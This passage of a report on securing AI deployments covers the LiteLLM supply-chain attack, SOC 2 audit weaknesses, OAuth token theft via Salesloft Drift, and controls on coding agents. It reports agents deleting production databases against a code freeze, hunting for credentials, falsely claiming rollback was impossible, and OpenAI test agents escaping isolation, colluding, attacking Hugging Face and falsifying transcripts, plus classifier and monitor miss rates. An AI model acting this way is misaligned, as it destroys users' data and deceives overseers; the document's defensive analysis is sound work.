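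In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, name three weaknesses in its release process. The process fetched the Trivy scanner without specifying a version, so it could pick up a malicious one. Every step ran in one shared environment, which held the long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM. Trivy could therefore read credentials it didn't need, and Dholakia and Jaff believe the attackers obtained them this way.

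The attackers then uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public site for Python packages. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* cites researchers who found that the malicious code was not in LiteLLM's public source code. A customer who reviewed that source code would therefore not have found it.

### Why a gateway is a valuable target

According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malicious versions searched for cloud credentials, database passwords, keys for logging in to other computers, and secrets in the computer's settings. They sent what they found to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Version 1.82.8 did this whenever any Python program started, even one that didn't use LiteLLM. Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* (2026) adds that the malware tried to spread to other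 servers and to install a program that would let the attackers back in.

Many companies run LiteLLM as a gateway, a single point through which all their products send requests to models. The gateway needs a key for each model provider, so one break-in can expose all the keys, as Techzine's *TeamPCP vergiftigt Python-libraries via supply chain-aanval* points out. A thief can then use the providers' models at the victim's expense. The Techzine article cites a count of more than 33,000 LiteLLM installations reachable from the internet.

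A gateway also handles every prompt and answer, which for the support agent include customers' emails, their order details and the model's tool calls. The malware of March 2026 targeted credentials, but malicious code in the same position could copy the emails or, without any prompt injection, insert a tool call for a refund that the model never requested.

### How many companies were affected

LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the time from upload to quarantine at 2 hours 32 minutes and counts more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is more plausible, both because PyPI runs the site and because 40 minutes is too short to account for that many downloads. At the average rate PyPI gives, about 1,700 installs a minute, 40 minutes would produce only 68,000 downloads even if everyone had received a malicious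 version. LiteLLM's warning covers a longer period than its estimate, applying to anyone who installed or upgraded the package before 16:00 that day.

There were probably fewer victims than the 119,000 downloads, because automated build systems may download the same package many times a day. One company could account for hundreds of downloads.

Mercor, a start-up that recruits experts to help train AI models, confirmed a security incident about a week later. It said it was one of thousands of affected companies, according to The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*. SANS Internet Storm Center described Mercor as the first organisation to acknowledge a breach from the compromise. SANS also relayed a claim by the criminal group Lapsus$, which has reason to exaggerate, that it had taken about 4 terabytes of data, including source code, video interviews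 and passports.

Estimates of the number of organisations affected vary. Krebs, a security journalist, reported in August that the attack had harvested secrets from more than 2,500 organisations, citing the security firm CloudSEK. But CloudSEK, which sells monitoring for such attacks, says its list reconstructs who was potentially exposed. Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026) reports that the Australian Federal Police estimate the whole campaign, which also included Trivy and many other tools, hit more than 1,000 organisations. Police charged two men in August with belonging to TeamPCP, the group that security firms blame for the campaign.

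### LiteLLM's certificates and the dispute over Delve

Before the attack, LiteLLM described itself on its website as "SOC-2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certified", according to TechInformed. (A SOC 2 report is not strictly a certification.) TechCrunch reported two days after the attack that Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software, had handled LiteLLM's earlier certification work. On 30 March, LiteLLM announced, without mentioning Delve, that it would seek recertification with Delve's competitor Vanta.

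Delve was already in a public dispute unrelated to the malware. The anonymous writer DeepDelver (2026) had accused the company in *Delve* of producing fake evidence and writing conclusions that audit firms merely approved. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises further allegations, including that conclusions were written before the audit period ended.

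Delve denies this. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* says that independent licensed auditors, not Delve, conduct the audits and issue the reports, and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence consists of standard templates. Delve later offered its customers free re-audits and penetration tests.

DeepDelver's claims are allegations, not the findings of a court or regulator. Even if they were true of some Delve customers, they wouldn't show that LiteLLM's audit was defective, and LiteLLM's change of supplier is not an admission that it was. LiteLLM has since obtained a new SOC 2 Type II report. Its announcement, *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*, mentions an independent auditor without naming the firm, so a buyer would have to check the report for the name.

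### The AICPA's warnings about "fast and easy" reports

Accountants had complained about hurried SOC 2 work before the Delve dispute became public. The Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, from February 2026, quotes members of the AICPA's SOC 2 working group, who describe dozens of software vendors, some of which promise compliance within weeks or even hours. Most of these vendors are not CPA firms and can't sign an opinion, so some have built networks of accounting firms, often small, to do the examinations. Terry O'Brien of Schellman said any five reports from such a firm might differ only in the client's logo.

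O'Brien and his colleagues work for firms that compete with the cheap providers, so they aren't neutral. They acknowledge that the software is useful because it can collect evidence directly from a client's systems, which saves everyone from taking dozens of screenshots. They object to auditors who accept what the software collects without judging whether it suits the client.

The AICPA acted on the complaint through peer review, in which accountants from outside a CPA firm inspect the quality of its work. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) describes instructions issued in May, under which inspecting a single SOC 2 examination is often not enough. If the timelines look unreasonably short, for instance, reviewers may select about five examinations led by different partners and compare the reports. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes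 and tests would suggest that the firm ignored differences between its clients. The reviewers could then judge the work "nonconforming", meaning that it failed to meet professional standards in some material respect. The firm might have to change its quality procedures or let an outsider review its finished work. AICPA staff also planned to contact review leaders early in the process, starting on 1 June.

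This could catch an auditor who ran the same tests on a payroll service and an AI agent. It is less likely to catch one who wrote five different reports and overlooked prompt injection in all of them, unless the peer reviewer knew to look for it. Buyers can make a similar comparison if several of their suppliers use the same auditor.

### Which controls would have helped

Some of the controls against such an attack belong to the publisher of a package and others to the companies that install it.

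**Pinned versions and hashes.** A company can pin a package to an exact version, as it can a downloaded model. A lock file pins every package in a product, including those that other packages require, and records a hash of each. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installs were unpinned and fetched the latest version. LiteLLM's official Docker image, which bundles the gateway with the packages it needs, used pinned versions and was not affected. If the support company had pinned version 1.82.6, its servers would have kept installing that version. But a developer who updated the lock file that morning could have recorded the malicious version along with a valid hash.

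The attackers also took over version labels for Trivy, so a build process that pinned the scanner by label could still have run malicious code. PyPI recommends pinning such tools to the identifier of an exact revision, because someone with access can move a label to different code.

**A delay before adopting new releases.** PyPI suggests setting the installation software to ignore any release less than, say, three days old. Three days would have been more than enough to avoid the LiteLLM malware. But a delay helps only if someone discovers the malware in the meantime, which is less likely if everyone waits. PyPI responds that security researchers regularly scan packages without waiting for users to install them. That is only a partial answer, because the first person to report the LiteLLM malware, Callum McMahon of the research company FutureSearch, noticed it when a bug in the malware crashed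 his computer. Without that bug, the malware might have gone undetected for more than three days. Companies also need a way to install urgent security fixes sooner, and some update tools skip the delay for those by default.

PyPI's Trusted Publishers feature gives a project's release process a new credential that soon expires, so the attackers could not have stored one for later use. They might still have used it immediately if they controlled the release process, so the publisher also has to keep tools like Trivy out of the publishing environment. LiteLLM has since separated such tools from its publishing environment and adopted Trusted Publishers.

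**Build provenance** is a signed record of the source code and build process that produced a package. The attackers bypassed LiteLLM's normal process, so their uploads would have lacked a valid record from it. A customer could have noticed the missing record only if LiteLLM normally published such records and the customer's software checked for them. Like the signature on a model file, provenance is evidence of where a package came from, but it doesn't show that the package is harmless.

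**Restricted outbound traffic.** The support agent's server needs to reach the model provider, the payment service, the shops' systems and little else. If the company had blocked every other address, the malware could have collected the credentials but not sent them to the attackers' site. Blocking is harder on the computers that build the product, because they have to download packages from public sites. An approved service may also pass data on to another address, as EchoLeak showed.

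Key rotation replaces a credential and cancels the old one, which limits how long a thief can use it. LiteLLM told affected users to treat every credential on the computer as compromised. An affected company should clean or rebuild the computer before rotating its keys, because malware that is still running could steal the new ones. It also has to cancel every old key, as Aqua's experience shows.

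### Missing requirements and poorly performed controls

The table compares these controls with the wording of SOC 2 and Annex A. The last column is an interpretation, and auditors could reasonably disagree with parts of it.

| Control | Clauses that invite it | Missing requirement or poor performance? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping publishing credentials away from the scanner | SOC 2 CC6.1, CC6.3; ISO 27001 A.8.2 | Poor performance, because a scanner has no need to publish releases |
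| Pinned versions and hashes | SOC 2 CC8.1; ISO 27001 A.8.19, A.8.32 | Mostly poor performance, because an automatic update is a change that nobody approved |
| Delay before adopting new releases | SOC 2 CC8.1; ISO 27001 A.5.21 | Missing requirement, because no clause sets a waiting time |
| Short-lived publishing credentials | SOC 2 CC6.1; ISO 27001 A.5.17 | Missing requirement, because a company may keep long-lived credentials if it protects them |
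| Build provenance | SOC 2 CC6.8; ISO 27001 A.5.21 | Missing requirement, because no clause asks for proof of how a package was built |
| Restricted outbound traffic | SOC 2 CC6.7; ISO 27001 A.8.20 | Poor performance if a server holding secrets can contact any address |
| Key rotation after a breach | SOC 2 CC7.4; ISO 27001 A.5.26 | Poor performance if old keys still work |

The frameworks covered this case better than they covered EchoLeak. A company that seriously applied their existing clauses on access and changes could have prevented most of the harm without any clause about AI. At LiteLLM, an auditor might have found the main weakness by asking which steps in the release process could read the publishing credentials. It is not public whether the earlier auditor asked this.

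The usual audit evidence could easily miss the same problem at a customer. An automatic update to the latest LiteLLM creates no ticket, so it never appears on the list of changes that an auditor samples for CC8.1. The auditor could instead ask for the lock file and compare it with the packages running on the server. That would probably take less than an hour for a product the size of the support agent.

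## Replit's deleted database and limits on coding agents

The attackers who tampered with LiteLLM wanted credentials. A coding agent, which writes and runs software for a developer, often already has such credentials and can do serious damage with them even if nobody attacks it. The best-known example, from July 2025, involves Replit, whose agent builds and hosts programs from plain-language requests.

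### The deletion during a code freeze

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-industry forum SaaStr, was nine days into testing Replit's agent when it wiped his production database, the one his live application used. The database held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to The Greek Courier (2025), a blog. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software. SFist (2025) reported that he had also told the agent in writing to show him all proposed changes before making them.

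The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, so he could not undo the deletion with a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state. Lemkin wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduced that the rollback did work. Some coverage, including California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, still said that he had no way to roll back. Replit's documentation, which The Stack quoted, lists database changes among the things a rollback covers.

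Lemkin's screenshots show the agent writing that it had "panicked". This is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true, and this agent had just been wrong about the rollback.

Most of the details come from Lemkin's posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion on 20 July and called it unacceptable. He offered a refund and promised to act on complaints about the code freeze, which the agent had been able to ignore. Fortune (2025) lists three other changes he announced: automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollbacks, and a "planning-only" mode in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risking live code.

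### A similar deletion in April 2026

PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental firms, lost its production database in much the same way on 24 April 2026. The company was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it hit a credential problem. According to Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway, without asking anyone.

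The volume held both the production database and its backups, so a single request deleted both. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. As in Lemkin's case, the first accounts overstated the data loss. Railway later recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware.

This case is better documented than Replit's because both the customer and the hosting provider published accounts. Abdelwahab, writing on Railway's blog, explains that the agent found a long-lived access token on disk and used it as an automated deployment script would. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website could undo it within 48 hours, but a deletion requested by a program took effect immediately. Abdelwahab says Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed these surrounding systems more than the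 model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*.

PocketOS already had the separate environment that Replit promised its users after July 2025. The separation failed because the token worked in both environments. A staging environment protects production data only if none of the credentials the agent can access work in production.

Two later reports describe similar accidents, though on weaker evidence. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), published on a Russian security site, reports that an agent running Claude Opus 5 destroyed a production database in July after mistaking it for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who told an agent to work on copies and leave the original files alone. The test folder contained 614 shortcuts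 to the originals. While clearing out the folder, the agent followed the shortcuts and deleted 48,218 original files in under two minutes. This story comes from a single Reddit post that has since been deleted.

None of these cases shows how often such accidents happen, since nobody has counted the sessions in which agents left the database alone.

### An instruction in a prompt and a limit in software

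Lemkin's freeze was only a text instruction to the model. The agent could still delete the production database, so the freeze depended on the model following it. Replit could have enforced the freeze by withdrawing the agent's permission to change that database. The database software would then have rejected the deletion, whatever the model had read or concluded.

Written instructions are still useful because they prevent many mistakes and can express preferences that permission settings can't, such as keeping a program's style consistent. But a developer can't test a prompt thoroughly enough to be sure that the model will always obey it. Database permissions are easier to check because the developer can quickly try a forbidden command on a test record.

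*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's account of work on its coding agent, lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. It may be overeager and go further than the user wanted. It may misjudge what an action affects, for example by treating a shared system as a test one. A prompt injection may have redirected it. Or the model may be pursuing a goal of its own, though Anthropic said at the time that it was not seeing this in practice. An enforced limit blocks the action in all four cases, so a company using the agent doesn't have to predict which one it will face.

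### Environments, credentials, tools and caps

The most basic limit is to keep test and production systems apart. A coding agent works with a database of invented or anonymised records, and its computer holds no credentials that work in production. Finished changes reach the live system through a release process, in which someone tests and approves them. ISO 27001 already covers this in Annex A control A.8.31, on separating development, test and production environments. An auditor might accept a diagram as evidence of the separation, but trying the agent's credentials on the production system would be more informative.

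An agent sometimes needs real data, for instance to find out why a customer's invoice is wrong. A read-only credential lets it look up records but not change or delete them, though it doesn't keep the data confidential. For tasks that involve changing data, the company can grant narrow rights, such as permission to add a note to an order but not to delete the order. Railway offers several levels of token, and the broadest gives access to everything in an account. Giving the agent a narrow token achieves little if a broad one is stored on the same computer, because the agent may find it. Anthropic's internal incident log includes an agent that met a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Outside services can also hold overly broad tokens, as the Salesloft Drift theft of 2025 showed.

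An allowlist names the tools an agent may use, and software outside the model rejects all others. It should cover arguments as well as tools, much as CaMeL's policies check the details of each refund. This is harder for coding agents because many of their tools are general-purpose. A rule that allows every Python program effectively allows everything, since a Python program can delete files or send data out. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some commands without a prompt by June 2026. It reports that 43 percent had rules for tools like Python, and another 5 percent allowed any command.

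Caps limit how much an agent can spend or change before it has to stop. Suppose a shop pays 80 refunds a day averaging 40 euros, or 3,200 euros in total. A daily cap of 4,000 euros would leave room for busy days, but an attacker could still take about 800 euros on an ordinary day. An attacker who used up the cap would also delay honest customers' refunds until someone raised it. The cap would still limit the total loss if an attacker filed a hundred tickets, each for slightly less than the approval threshold.

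A cap on deletions has to count the records or files that would disappear, rather than requests. PocketOS lost everything in one request, so a cap of ten deletion requests an hour would not have helped. In the TechRadar case, a pause after 1,000 files would have saved more than 47,000 originals, but it would also have interrupted a legitimate cleanup of about 7,300 files.

### Sandboxes

In a sandbox like the one for testing downloaded models, the limits apply to every program the agent starts, including programs it has just written. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox for Claude Code in which the operating system enforces two kinds of isolation. Filesystem isolation lets the agent change files only in its working folder. Network isolation sends all internet traffic through a separate program outside the sandbox, which allows connections only to approved sites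 and asks the user about new ones.

Anthropic explains that the sandbox's file and network restrictions depend on each other. An agent with free network access could send out secret files, and one with free access to files could tamper with the system and escape the network restrictions. The sandbox as described blocks changes outside the working folder but may still allow reads, so an agent might find a token elsewhere on the disk, as the one at PocketOS did. The network rules would then have to stop the agent from using the token, and they might not if its task required a connection to the hosting provider.

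The online version of Claude Code avoids part of this problem by keeping the real credentials outside the agent's sandbox. To upload code, the agent sends a request with a limited credential to an intermediary program. The intermediary adds the real credential only after checking that the code is going to the permitted branch (a separate line of development). Our support company could handle its payment credential the same way.

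Stronger isolation takes more work. Anthropic documents options for Claude Code that range from limits on individual commands to a separate virtual machine. Even a well-built sandbox usually has to leave some outgoing routes open. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that failures along those routes led Anthropic to revise its designs.

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped their isolation during tests of their ability to attack software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the agents got onto the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face and at OpenAI itself. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the case for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They found that about 1,200 agents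 communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had not applied the safeguards of its commercial products to these tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. OpenAI has since started moving risky work into virtual machines with two independent layers of network control, and securing or replacing the shared services that sandboxes can reach. It has also extended automated monitoring of the models' written reasoning. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The company says its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, but the METR investigation did not assess OpenAI's remedies.

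### Approval gates and approval fatigue

An approval gate holds an action until a person or a separate check allows it. Claude Code originally asked the user before running most commands or changing files. People who answer many such prompts may stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic has published several relevant figures of its own, but it has a commercial interest in the subject because customers can give more work to an agent that interrupts them less.

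| Measure | Result | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in permission prompts after sandboxing (2025) | 84% | Internal use, no sample size given |
| Prompts that users approve | 93%, later 97% | Claude Code users, no sample size given |
| Dangerous commands that people refused | 13.6% | 1,053 paid testers, one command each |
| The same commands, blocked by a classifier | 89% | 1,053 commands |
| Harmless actions that the classifier blocked | 0.4% | 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees |
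| Dangerous overeager actions that it allowed | 17% | 52 real actions |
| Attempts to send data out that it allowed | 5.7% | 1,000 artificial examples |

The approval rate alone doesn't show whether users review commands carefully. If 98 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfectly careful user will approve 98 percent of them. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code shows them, but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. This comparison doesn't show how carefully users review commands either, since people may reject a plan because they would prefer a different design.

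The experiment with paid testers is much better evidence. Each tester worked on a coding task, and partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of the 1,053 testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer with a live database, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful.

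The decline during a session is consistent with fatigue. Sandboxing could help, because an 84 percent reduction in prompts would turn 50 into eight. But testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session, so reducing the number of prompts is unlikely to be enough. People may also need to expect some bad requests and to see the likely consequences in plain terms. "Delete the production database and its backups" would be harder to approve by accident than a line of code containing a volume number.

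At the shop where one person approves 80 refunds a day, a SOC 2 auditor who sampled 25 refunds would find 25 recorded approvals and note no exceptions, even if the approver had read none of the requests. The shop could copy Anthropic's method by occasionally inserting fake refund requests that never pay out and recording how many the approver catches. The catch rate would give the auditor some idea of whether the control works.

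### A classifier in place of some approvals

Claude Code's auto mode leaves most of these decisions to a classifier, which is itself a language model. Read-only actions and edits inside the project folder skip the classifier. Every other action gets a quick first check for danger, which errs toward blocking. If that check flags the action, a second check reasons about it at more length and makes the final decision. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow something dangerous, or the content the agent has read, which might contain a prompt injection.

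When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program asks a person to decide. If nobody is available, the program stops.

The classifier's first check alone blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions (the false positive rate) and allowed 6.6 percent of overeager ones (the false negative rate). Adding the second check cut the false positive rate to 0.4 percent but raised the false negative rate to 17 percent. At those final rates, if an agent made 10,000 harmless tool calls and ten dangerous ones, the classifier would block about 40 of the harmless calls and allow one or two of the dangerous ones.

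The 17 percent figure matters most because it comes from real sessions, but it is based on only 52 cases. Even if those were a random sample of such actions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic says that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" some work doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the work's history.

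In the later experiment, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught only six that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the total to just 943. The testers were tired, and more attentive reviewers might catch more of the commands that the classifier misses.

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is less convincing. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The comparison also relied on another model to grade the harm.

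Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test in which the classifier did much worse, missing 81 percent of the dangerous actions across 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. Many of the missed actions were edits to files in the project folder, which the classifier never examines. The testers chose cases where the user's permission was unclear, so the result doesn't show how often the classifier misses dangerous actions in ordinary use. But short, vague requests are common, and editing a settings file can be as consequential as running a command.

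The classifier adds a separate judgement, but it isn't a hard limit like a read-only credential. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using the mode in isolated environments, and the company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Our support company could let such a classifier approve most of its coding agent's commands in a test environment, but it shouldn't rely on one to protect the only copy of its customers' data.

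### Undoing actions and recording them

A company can tolerate a higher error rate in approvals for actions it can reverse. Railway's 48-hour delay is a soft delete, which hides the data first and destroys it only when the delay ends. A shop could similarly hold refunds for a few hours and outgoing emails for a few minutes. These delays help only if someone checks for problems in the meantime, and customers would notice a long one.

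A company should keep at least one backup in a separate place, under a credential that the agent can't reach, and practise restoring from it. PocketOS kept its backups on the volume that the agent deleted, and the developer in the TechRadar story lost the stored versions of his files along with the originals. SOC 2's specific criteria on backups and on testing recovery plans belong to the Availability category, so a report on Security alone may not cover them. A buyer can ask when the supplier last restored its database from a backup and how long it took.

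Logs help a company work out what to reverse. They should record prompts, tool calls, results, and who or what approved each action. The agent's own account isn't a substitute because it can be false, as the claim about Lemkin's rollback was. The agent must also be unable to edit the log. In the Hugging Face case, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. The support company can compare the agent's log with the payment service's records, which the agent has no permission to change.

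## The Salesloft Drift token theft and the access given to AI integrations

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database found its access token on a disk it could read. When a company connects an AI product to its other software, the product's supplier often holds the token instead, on servers the company never sees. In August 2025, attackers used tokens stolen from the sales software firm Salesloft to read records that Salesloft's customers kept in Salesforce, an online system for sales and support data. The tokens belonged to Drift, an AI chatbot business Salesloft had bought the year before, according to The Record.

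### From a GitHub account to customers' records

The attackers broke in months before they stole the tokens. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* quotes the company's summary of an investigation by Mandiant, Google's incident response firm. Between March and June 2025, the attackers had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, where developers keep source code. They downloaded code, added a guest user and explored the Salesloft and Drift systems. They then entered Drift's environment on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and took the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other software.

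CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into the GitHub account, how they reached AWS, or why the tokens were there. *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025), by the security firm SpecterOps, argues that Salesloft kept deployment secrets in GitHub, so whoever controlled the GitHub account could also reach AWS. That is plausible, but Salesloft's summary neither confirms it nor rules it out.

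The thefts from Salesforce ran from 8 August to at least 18 August, according to Google's threat intelligence team. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the attackers counted the customer accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases in a system, exported large volumes of data, and then searched the exports for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for the data storage service Snowflake. Google's team thinks the attackers mainly wanted credentials. Support cases are a likely place to find them, because people asking for help may paste a password or key into a ticket.

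Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. Like CloudSEK's list of LiteLLM victims, this figure covers exposed organisations, and attackers may not have taken data from all of them.

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active Drift token, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. Salesloft had indicated that customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce were safe, but Google reported on 28 August that the attackers had also taken tokens for Drift Email and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google told customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Salesforce's connection with Salesloft resumed on 7 September, according to SecurityWeek.

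### How delegated access works

OAuth is the usual standard for letting one application act in another on a user's behalf. Suppose a shop owner wants to connect our support agent to the shop's order system.

1. The owner clicks "connect" in the support company's product. The product sends the owner's browser to the order system's login page and asks for certain scopes, which are kinds of access such as reading orders or issuing refunds.
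2. The owner logs in there and approves the scopes. The support company never sees the password.
3. The order system sends the browser back with a temporary code. The support company's server exchanges the code for an access token, and often also gets a refresh token, which it can use to obtain new access tokens without asking the owner again.
4. Whenever the agent looks up an order or requests a refund, its software sends the access token with the request. The order system checks that the token is genuine, has not expired and covers the action.

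The owner takes part only in the first two steps. Months later, the agent can still answer a ticket at three in the morning, which is what the shop is paying for. This arrangement is much safer than giving the support company a password, because the owner can limit the agent's access and cancel it without affecting anyone else's access.

But most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. A thief with a stolen token doesn't have to log in, so a second login factor, such as a code sent to the owner's phone, gives no protection. The token passes the order system's usual checks. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) says requests made with stolen tokens "appear legitimate to resource servers". In the Drift case, Google found no vulnerability in Salesforce's core platform.

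Customers who connected Drift to Salesforce made the security of their Salesforce data depend on the security of Salesloft's cloud systems, though SpecterOps points out that most probably saw Drift as just an approved app. The attackers could therefore reach hundreds of companies by breaking into Salesloft.

### Limiting what a stolen token can do

A separate identity for each agent makes misuse easier to find. Google told Drift's customers to search Salesforce's logs for unusual activity by the user account that Drift used to connect. If an administrator had connected Drift under a personal account, the attackers' queries would be mixed with the administrator's own work. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends giving agents their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, linked to the person or system that operates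 them. Separate identities wouldn't stop a thief from using an agent's token, but they would show which agent's token was used.

Narrow scopes reduce what the thief can take. The Drift Email thefts reached only those of a company's accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift. Within Salesforce, a chatbot that records sales enquiries may not need to read old support cases. Scopes are often too coarse to make this distinction, so NIST points to a newer OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, which lets an application ask for more specific permissions. The support agent might then be allowed to issue refunds only up to 60 euros and only from one shop, whereas an ordinary scope would cover every refund.

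Short-lived access tokens give limited protection when attackers also have refresh tokens, as the Drift attackers did. Even if each access token had expired after an hour, they might have been able to keep getting new ones until 20 August. One remedy is to replace the refresh token each time the software uses it and cancel the old one. If a thief and the real software both have a copy, whichever uses it second will present a cancelled token, and the server can raise an alarm.

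Binding a token to its holder deals more directly with token copying. Under Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), an OAuth extension, the agent's software keeps a private key and signs a short proof for each request. The receiving system accepts the token only with a proof from the matching key, so a stolen token is useless by itself. NIST says this can mitigate many token thefts. DPoP would not have helped Drift's customers if Drift had stored the keys with the tokens and the attackers had copied both. Storing the keys in hardware that never releases them would prevent the keys from being copied, although an attacker who controlled Drift's servers might still be able to send requests from there.

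Unusual volume can reveal a theft even if every request looks valid. One query that Google published could return up to 10,000 support cases. If our support agent looks up one order for each of a shop's 400 daily tickets, it would take 25 days to look up 10,000 records. The order system could alert someone at 1,000 records a day, or refuse to return any more. Some of the attackers' requests came through Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, so a rule accepting Drift's tokens only from Drift's servers would have blocked them. The attackers deleted their query jobs, but the logs remained, so customers could still investigate.

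Revoking a token stops further use of it but doesn't recover data already stolen. The mass revocation came 12 days after the first known thefts. Customers also had to replace any passwords and keys in the stolen records, which could be much slower than revoking one token. To respond quickly, a company needs an inventory of its connected applications that lists each one's scopes, who approved it and when it last made a request. Without this inventory, the company may not know that it has a token to revoke.

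SOC 2's access and supplier criteria could cover all of this, but an auditor of one of Drift's customers might accept a review of employee accounts and a questionnaire from Salesloft. Neither would show what Drift's token allowed. The list of connected applications in Salesforce, with their permissions, would be better evidence and quick to collect. At Salesloft, as at LiteLLM, the auditor could ask which people and programs can read the stored credentials.

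### MCP connections

Our support company could connect its agent to shops' systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to link AI applications to tools and data. The AI application runs an MCP client, which sends requests to an MCP server in front of each tool. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the specification released on 28 July, sets the current rules for access. These rules build on OAuth and separate requirements for developers from recommendations.

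| Subject | What the specification says | What it leaves to the implementer |
|---|---|---|
| Use of authorization | Optional; web connections that support it should follow these rules | Whether to have it at all, and how local programs protect their credentials |
| Tokens for one server | Clients must name the intended server, and servers must reject tokens meant for others | Whether the system that issues tokens supports this restriction |
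| Scopes | Clients should request only what they need | How finely each server divides its permissions |
| Token life | Issuers should keep access tokens short-lived | The actual number of minutes or days |
| Refresh tokens | Issuers must replace them for public clients, which can't keep a secret of their own | Whether to replace them for other clients |
| Storage | Clients and servers must store tokens securely | The choice of storage and who can read it |
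| Inventory, volume alerts and speed of revocation | No specific rule | All of it |

The rule that a token works at only one server is the strictest of these. If the support agent also connects to a parcel-tracking server that turns out to be malicious, the order system will reject the token that server received from the agent, because it was meant for parcel tracking. A server that calls another service must also get a separate token instead of passing on the agent's. The rule would not have stopped the Drift thefts, because the attackers used Salesforce tokens at Salesforce, where they were meant to work.

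The scope rules depend on careful server developers. A server should specify which scopes a request needs. If it doesn't, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. Under the specification, this list should contain only the minimum for basic use, but if a developer includes refund access, clients will request it by default.

An agent can also start with permission to read orders and request more access when it first needs to pay a refund. This follows least privilege, but the client should keep its earlier scopes when it requests new ones, so the agent's access tends to grow. Frequent requests can cause approval fatigue, which NIST compares to attacks in which thieves send someone login prompts until the person approves one without thinking.

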